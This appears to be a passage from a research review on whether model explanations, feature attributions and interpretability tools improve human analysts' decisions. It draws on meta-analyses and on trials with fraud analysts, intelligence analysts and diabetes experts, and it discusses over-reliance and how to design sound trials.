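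Oh and Jin limit their argument to causes and mechanisms, so it doesn't rule out claims about associations. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, show that a suitable summary of an accurate model can estimate a relationship in the data. In their example, a network predicts students' maths grades from many attributes. Averaging its predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade estimates how the two grades are related. This estimate was fairly precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, but uncertain outside that range, where there were few students. The estimate doesn't show that improving students' Portuguese would improve their maths.

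Findings from inside scientific models are mixed. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, describe sparse autoencoders that recovered known binding sites from protein models. But in single-cell models, attention patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate which. Biologists could judge both findings only because they had independent knowledge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore treats a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the world, to be tested separately.

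In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, and tested whether each of 4,285 units predicted any of 141 later diagnoses. Of the 604,185 possible pairs, 4,463 passed a strict statistical threshold. Of these associations, 69.3% replicated in one group of new patients and 74.3% in another. A unit for cirrhosis, for example, predicted later liver cancer in all four groups of patients studied.

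Nearly half of the high-risk imaging units corresponded to findings that the radiology reports didn't consistently mention, though an ideal reasoner would have extracted them from the scans. The evidence that these findings matter comes from the new patients' outcomes, and no fidelity test could have supplied it. This evidence shows only an association. A doctor might use such a unit to decide whom to monitor more closely, but treating whatever it detects wouldn't necessarily prevent the disease.

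## Do these explanations help analysts make better decisions?

Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions, but few involve working analysts, and hardly any show people a model's internal steps.

### The average effect

A meta-analysis combines many experiments by converting each result into an effect size:

effect size = (average score in one condition − average score in the other) / typical spread of individual scores

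If accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points from one reviewer to the next, an effect size of 0.2 is a difference of 2 points.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (effect size 0.23). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In another, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

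Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference to either comparison. This is a fairly weak test of explanations, because the experiments that included them also differed from the rest in their tasks, participants and models.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) avoids much of this problem by analyzing experiments that had their own control groups. It covers 27 papers in which people chose between fixed options that were either right or wrong.

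| Comparison | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with explanation, against no AI help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction with explanation, against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the prediction. With the 10-point spread above, adding an explanation would raise accuracy by about 0.9 points. Even that may be too high, because the weaker studies reported larger gains, and the effect in the most careful ones could be zero. The effect also varies between tasks, so an explanation may help in one setting and harm in another.

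*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis, is more favourable. It used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Compared with working alone, people improved more with AI help when the AI gave an explanation. The result is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. It also doesn't show that people judged the AI's output more accurately, because when the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that makes the person follow it more often tends to raise their score.

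### Following the model only when it is right

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong outputs is over-reliance, and rejecting right ones is under-reliance. Overall accuracy can rise while reliance becomes less appropriate, as in this invented example of a fraud reviewer:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
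|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right | 85% | 95% |
| Overrides the model when it is wrong | 40% | 15% |
| Correct decisions per 100 if the model is right on 80 | 76 | 79 |
| Correct decisions per 100 if the model is right on 60 | 67 | 63 |

When the model is right on 80 of 100 payments, the reviewer makes three more correct decisions with the explanations than without them. But she catches only 3 of the model's 20 errors instead of 8, and she would have made 80 correct decisions by following the model every time. If fraudsters change their methods and the model is right on only 60 payments, she makes four fewer correct decisions with the explanations. Researchers who reported only the gain of three would recommend the explanations.

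Many studies measure trust instead. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that researchers measure trust with questionnaires or by how often people agree with the AI. Neither measure shows whether the trust is deserved. The reviewer in the example would agree with the model more often, and might well report more trust, while missing more of its errors.

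Ratings of understanding have a similar weakness. Rong and colleagues found that explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on how well they did when tested. ContextualSHAP's ratings measured only the feeling of understanding.

### Fraud analysts with and without attributions

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed past payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. Its system normally approves payments below 500, rejects those above 617 and sends the uncertain ones in between to human reviewers. The analysts could approve a payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

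The analysts worked under seven conditions, with 500 payments in each. In one they saw only the payment's details, and in another they also saw the model's score. Three conditions added the top six features from a different attribution method each (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter or LIME). The last two were placebos, which listed either randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

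The main measure was the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through wrong decisions:

lost revenue = cost of missed frauds and wrongly declined payments / value of all genuine payments if approved

The researchers set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the payment amount and the cost of declining a genuine payment at 0.8 times. They valued an approved genuine payment at four times its amount, because the customer may return. In a batch of three genuine payments and one fraud, each for £100, the genuine payments are worth £1,200. Either mistake alone gives 75% accuracy, but missing the fraud costs £300, or 25% of that value, while declining one genuine payment costs £80, or about 7%.

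| Shown to the analysts | Lost revenue | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 seconds |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 seconds |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 seconds |
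| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 seconds |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 seconds |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, although the change in lost revenue could be due to chance. The times include ten minutes for each escalation, so about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from escalating fewer payments.

Adding attributions did not significantly improve any measure of correctness, and it slowed the analysts down. The placebos did about as well as the real attributions. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts learned little from the attributions because they and the model rely on much the same signals. This fits Guo and colleagues' result that an attribution adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction.

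Analysts were more often sure of their decisions when they had an explanation. They were sure 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Analysts using LIME were therefore the most confident but also had the highest losses, though the difference in losses could be due to chance.

The share of frauds caught fell from 49% to 39%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. About 15% of reviewed payments were fraudulent, which suggests roughly 75 frauds per condition, so the drop represents only seven or eight cases. It still deserves a larger trial because missed fraud is the retailer's most expensive error.

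The trial had only three analysts, so it is weak evidence about fraud teams in general. The conditions also came in a fixed order, starting with the payment details and then the score, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. The analysts may have learned to ignore the explanations by the time they reached the placebos.

An earlier study with the same three analysts reported that attributions significantly raised accuracy. In that study, half the payments were fraudulent, the analysts couldn't escalate, and all errors counted equally. The later trial changed all three at once, so it can't show which change removed the benefit, but its conditions are much closer to the analysts' normal work.

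In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the attributions helped them find parts of the record to look at. They wanted more context, such as whether the highlighted features agreed with the organisation's past decisions and whether the information was accurate. The trial didn't test whether this context would have improved their decisions.

### Intelligence analysts and a search system

Explaining the system's process helped analysts in a small study of intelligence work. For *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) recruited ten analysts from the UK's police, National Crime Agency, military and prison service. In an exercise based on a real investigation, each analyst had to work out who owned a mobile phone linked to the sale of an illegal gun.

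The analysts put questions to Pan, a system that turns a question in ordinary language into a series of searches. All ten saw a diagram of the people, phones and organisations that Pan had found. Five could also read what each search step was meant to do and what its limits were.

Pan looked for indirect connections only up to three links away. One analyst who had the descriptions first assumed that an empty result meant there was no connection, then read about this limit and corrected the mistake within seconds. Another, who did not have the descriptions, misunderstood what a search had covered and dismissed a person as a "red herring". A third overlooked a key potential suspect after assuming that Pan had returned every indirect connection.

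The researchers classified the analysts' remarks and compared how often each type occurred in ten minutes. Analysts with the descriptions showed more understanding of the system (p = 0.042) and less misunderstanding (p = 0.005). They less often paused for more than three minutes between questions (p = 0.009), and they settled on an answer sooner. The two groups understood the facts of the investigation about equally well, and all ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis that the data supported. The study therefore shows that analysts with the descriptions used the tool better and worked faster, but not that they reached more accurate conclusions.

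Each group had only five people, the study used one scenario, and a researcher operated Pan for the participants over a video call. The tests were one-tailed, so they could detect differences only in the expected direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would double the p-values. The results for misunderstanding and pauses would still be below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the result for understanding would not.

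The descriptions probably helped because they gave the analysts information that the results didn't. An empty result, for example, looks the same whether no connection exists or the search stopped too early. Pan's developers could also describe its steps accurately because they had designed them. Nobody can yet accurately describe most of what happens inside a language model.

### Explaining the data, the features or both

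No common type of explanation is clearly best for decisions about individual cases. Haag found that, compared with showing the prediction alone, feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the effect of feature attributions was significantly above zero, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. The best type may also depend on the task. Haag cites an experiment in which counterfactuals made classifying medical images more mentally demanding, and suggests that they may be more useful for learning how a system behaves.

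Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *EXMOS*, tested a different task, closer to an auditor's. They gave 70 people with experience of diabetes care 15 minutes to improve a model that predicts the disease. Participants could drop variables, exclude patients with extreme values or accept automatic corrections to the training data, then retrain the model and see its new accuracy. Each person saw one of three dashboards:

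- **Data (25 people).** This described the distribution of the training data and its quality problems, such as extreme values.
- **Model (27 people).** This showed the overall importance of each variable and a set of simple rules that approximated the model.
- **Both (18 people).** This combined the other two.

The group that saw both dashboards achieved significantly higher accuracy than either of the other groups, and about 89% of its members improved the model. The paper reports that 59% did so with the data dashboard and 40% with the model dashboard, but these two figures seem to be swapped, since 59.25% fits 16 of 27 people and 40% fits 10 of 25. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between these two groups.

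The three groups gave similar ratings for their trust in the system and their understanding of it, and scored about the same when tested on it. Measuring only those things would not have revealed the difference in what people achieved. However, users of the combined dashboard found the task more demanding.

The researchers excluded 22 of the original 92 recruits because they hadn't finished the tasks or the questions. If more of them came from the combined group, which ended up the smallest, the people who remained in that group may have been unusually persistent. Every group received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether any of the dashboards was better than no explanation.

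Interviews with another 30 people suggest why information about the data was useful. Sixteen said the model dashboard alone was insufficient or gave them nothing to act on. One participant could see that accuracy had risen but not why. Participants already had views on which variables matter in diabetes, whereas the data dashboard showed them faults they could correct in the records.

### Showing people the internal steps

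Trials in which people use circuits or activation descriptions to make decisions are hard to find. The contests with planted behaviours and Guo and colleagues' toxic-comment audit mostly used language models in place of people. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) reports one of the few user studies. It describes how ELIA, a web application that presents attributions and circuit traces to non-experts, works and how students used it.

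ELIA analyses the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. One of its three pages shows heat maps of attributions, another compares the prompt's activation with typical activations for tasks such as translation, and the third traces a circuit. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives an image of each chart and a summary of the data, then writes an explanation in English or German.

To check the text, the same model splits it into separate claims. A program compares claims about numbers and labels with the data behind the chart. For claims that are harder to check automatically, Qwen judges whether they are consistent with the data. The system verified 181 of 204 claims about attributions (89%) and 297 of 308 about circuits (96%).

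These figures probably overstate the accuracy of the looser claims. For the prompt "The capital of France is", one claim was that the early layers break down and encode the basic elements of the input. The checker accepted this because it matched a general principle about early layers, but that only makes the claim plausible and doesn't show what OLMo did with this prompt.

The check also compares the text with the circuit, so a correct description of an inaccurate circuit would pass. Eidt and Feldhus tested the circuits separately by ablating the features and paths they found. This changed the model's output much more than ablating random ones, which is evidence that those parts mattered, but not that Qwen described their roles correctly.

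Eighteen computer science students, most with little or moderate experience of language models, then tried the application for about an hour. On three multiple-choice questions per page, the novices averaged 95%, the intermediate users 98% and the experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the explanations helped close the gap between novices and experts. But the questions may have been easy, and 18 people are too few to rule out a real difference between the groups. More importantly, the study reports no results for students who saw the charts without the text, so we can't tell how much the text added.

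The students preferred interactive charts, and many found the main circuit graph overwhelming. They often relied on the person running the session for context, and a working analyst wouldn't have that help. They rated the application and answered questions about it, but didn't make any decisions that understanding the model better could have improved.

### When an explanation persuades too well

Explanation tools produce reasons for wrong outputs as readily as for right ones. If a fraud model flags a genuine payment, its attribution still lists features that raised the fraud score, and a language model can turn that list into a convincing paragraph. The reviewer may then trust the flag because the explanation is well written. The risk is greater with activation verbalizers, which often confabulate.

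Experiments show that explanations can mislead people, but they don't show that fluency is the cause. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations led users to trust biased models. Haag describes an investment task in which attributions changed how people weighed information and sometimes led to worse decisions. But people don't accept everything labelled as an explanation. The fraud analysts rated the random and irrelevant features poorly, even though their decisions hardly changed.

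One promising remedy is to tell people when the model was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 370 effect sizes from the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session and were never told the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with this feedback.

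In experiments with explanations but no feedback, people with AI help did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by an effect size of 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although this estimate comes from only 24 effect sizes and the true value could be zero or below. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This is probably because feedback teaches people which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so something other than feedback may explain the pattern.

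A bank could apply this by training reviewers on old payments whose outcomes it knows, including some that the model got wrong. Training this way would be harder in live work because a cardholder may dispute a payment weeks later. Intelligence analysts may never learn whether a judgment was correct. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback can prevent people from learning.

Another remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer, for instance by asking for their own decision first. Vaccaro and colleagues cite work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos which found that this can reduce over-reliance, and work by Vasconcelos and colleagues which found that explanations themselves can also reduce it. The second finding is compatible with the other results, since an explanation should help people reject a wrong answer if it makes the error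 easy to check, but may not if it only argues for the answer.

Organisations can also divide the work so that people don't have to judge every output. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task had better results, both compared with people alone and compared with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This finding is exploratory too.

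### What a sound trial needs

Amarasinghe and colleagues call for a real task, real data, real users and an analysis that can isolate the effect of the explanation. The fraud trial shows why the task should include its costs and available actions. The LIME condition had the highest accuracy but also the largest loss of revenue, so which tool looked best would have depended on the measure chosen.

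The control group should see the prediction without the explanation. An earlier study gave five anaesthetists a model's warnings of low blood oxygen and SHAP values, and compared their performance with and without this help. It found a clear benefit, but the warnings alone might have produced it. In Haag's analysis, the effect is nearly six times as large when the comparison is with no AI help rather than with the prediction alone. A placebo group is also useful, because any extra text on the screen may make people read more carefully.

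A trial should also separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of any new information that comes with it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people judge whether used cars are reasonably priced. Some see only the AI's overall advice, others also see its separate advice based on the photographs and on the technical details, and others see the overall advice with an explanation. Experts set the correct answers without seeing the AI's advice. This design can show whether people benefit from learning that the two sources disagree or from reading the AI's reasons.

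Trials need enough cases in which the model is wrong, and should report the results for those cases separately. If a model is right on 80% of payments, a session of 100 payments contains only 20 chances to observe over-reliance. Adding more errors would give a better estimate, but participants might notice and become more suspicious than they are at work. Running the trial for longer at the normal error rate avoids this problem.

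Small effects also require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual significance threshold, a simple two-group trial needs about 16/d² people per group. For Haag's estimate of 0.09, that is almost 2,000 per group, far more fraud analysts than most companies employ. A more practical design has each analyst judge many cases both with and without explanations, in random order. It should still include as many analysts as possible, since results from three people may reflect their personal habits.

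A few sessions can't show how a tool affects an analyst's skill over several years. In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced defence analysts, who said they learned what is normal in their field by reading many reports. A tool that extracts the main facts would save them time, but it might make them worse at noticing when something is unusual or missing. A trial could test for this by asking analysts to work without the tool again after several months of using it.
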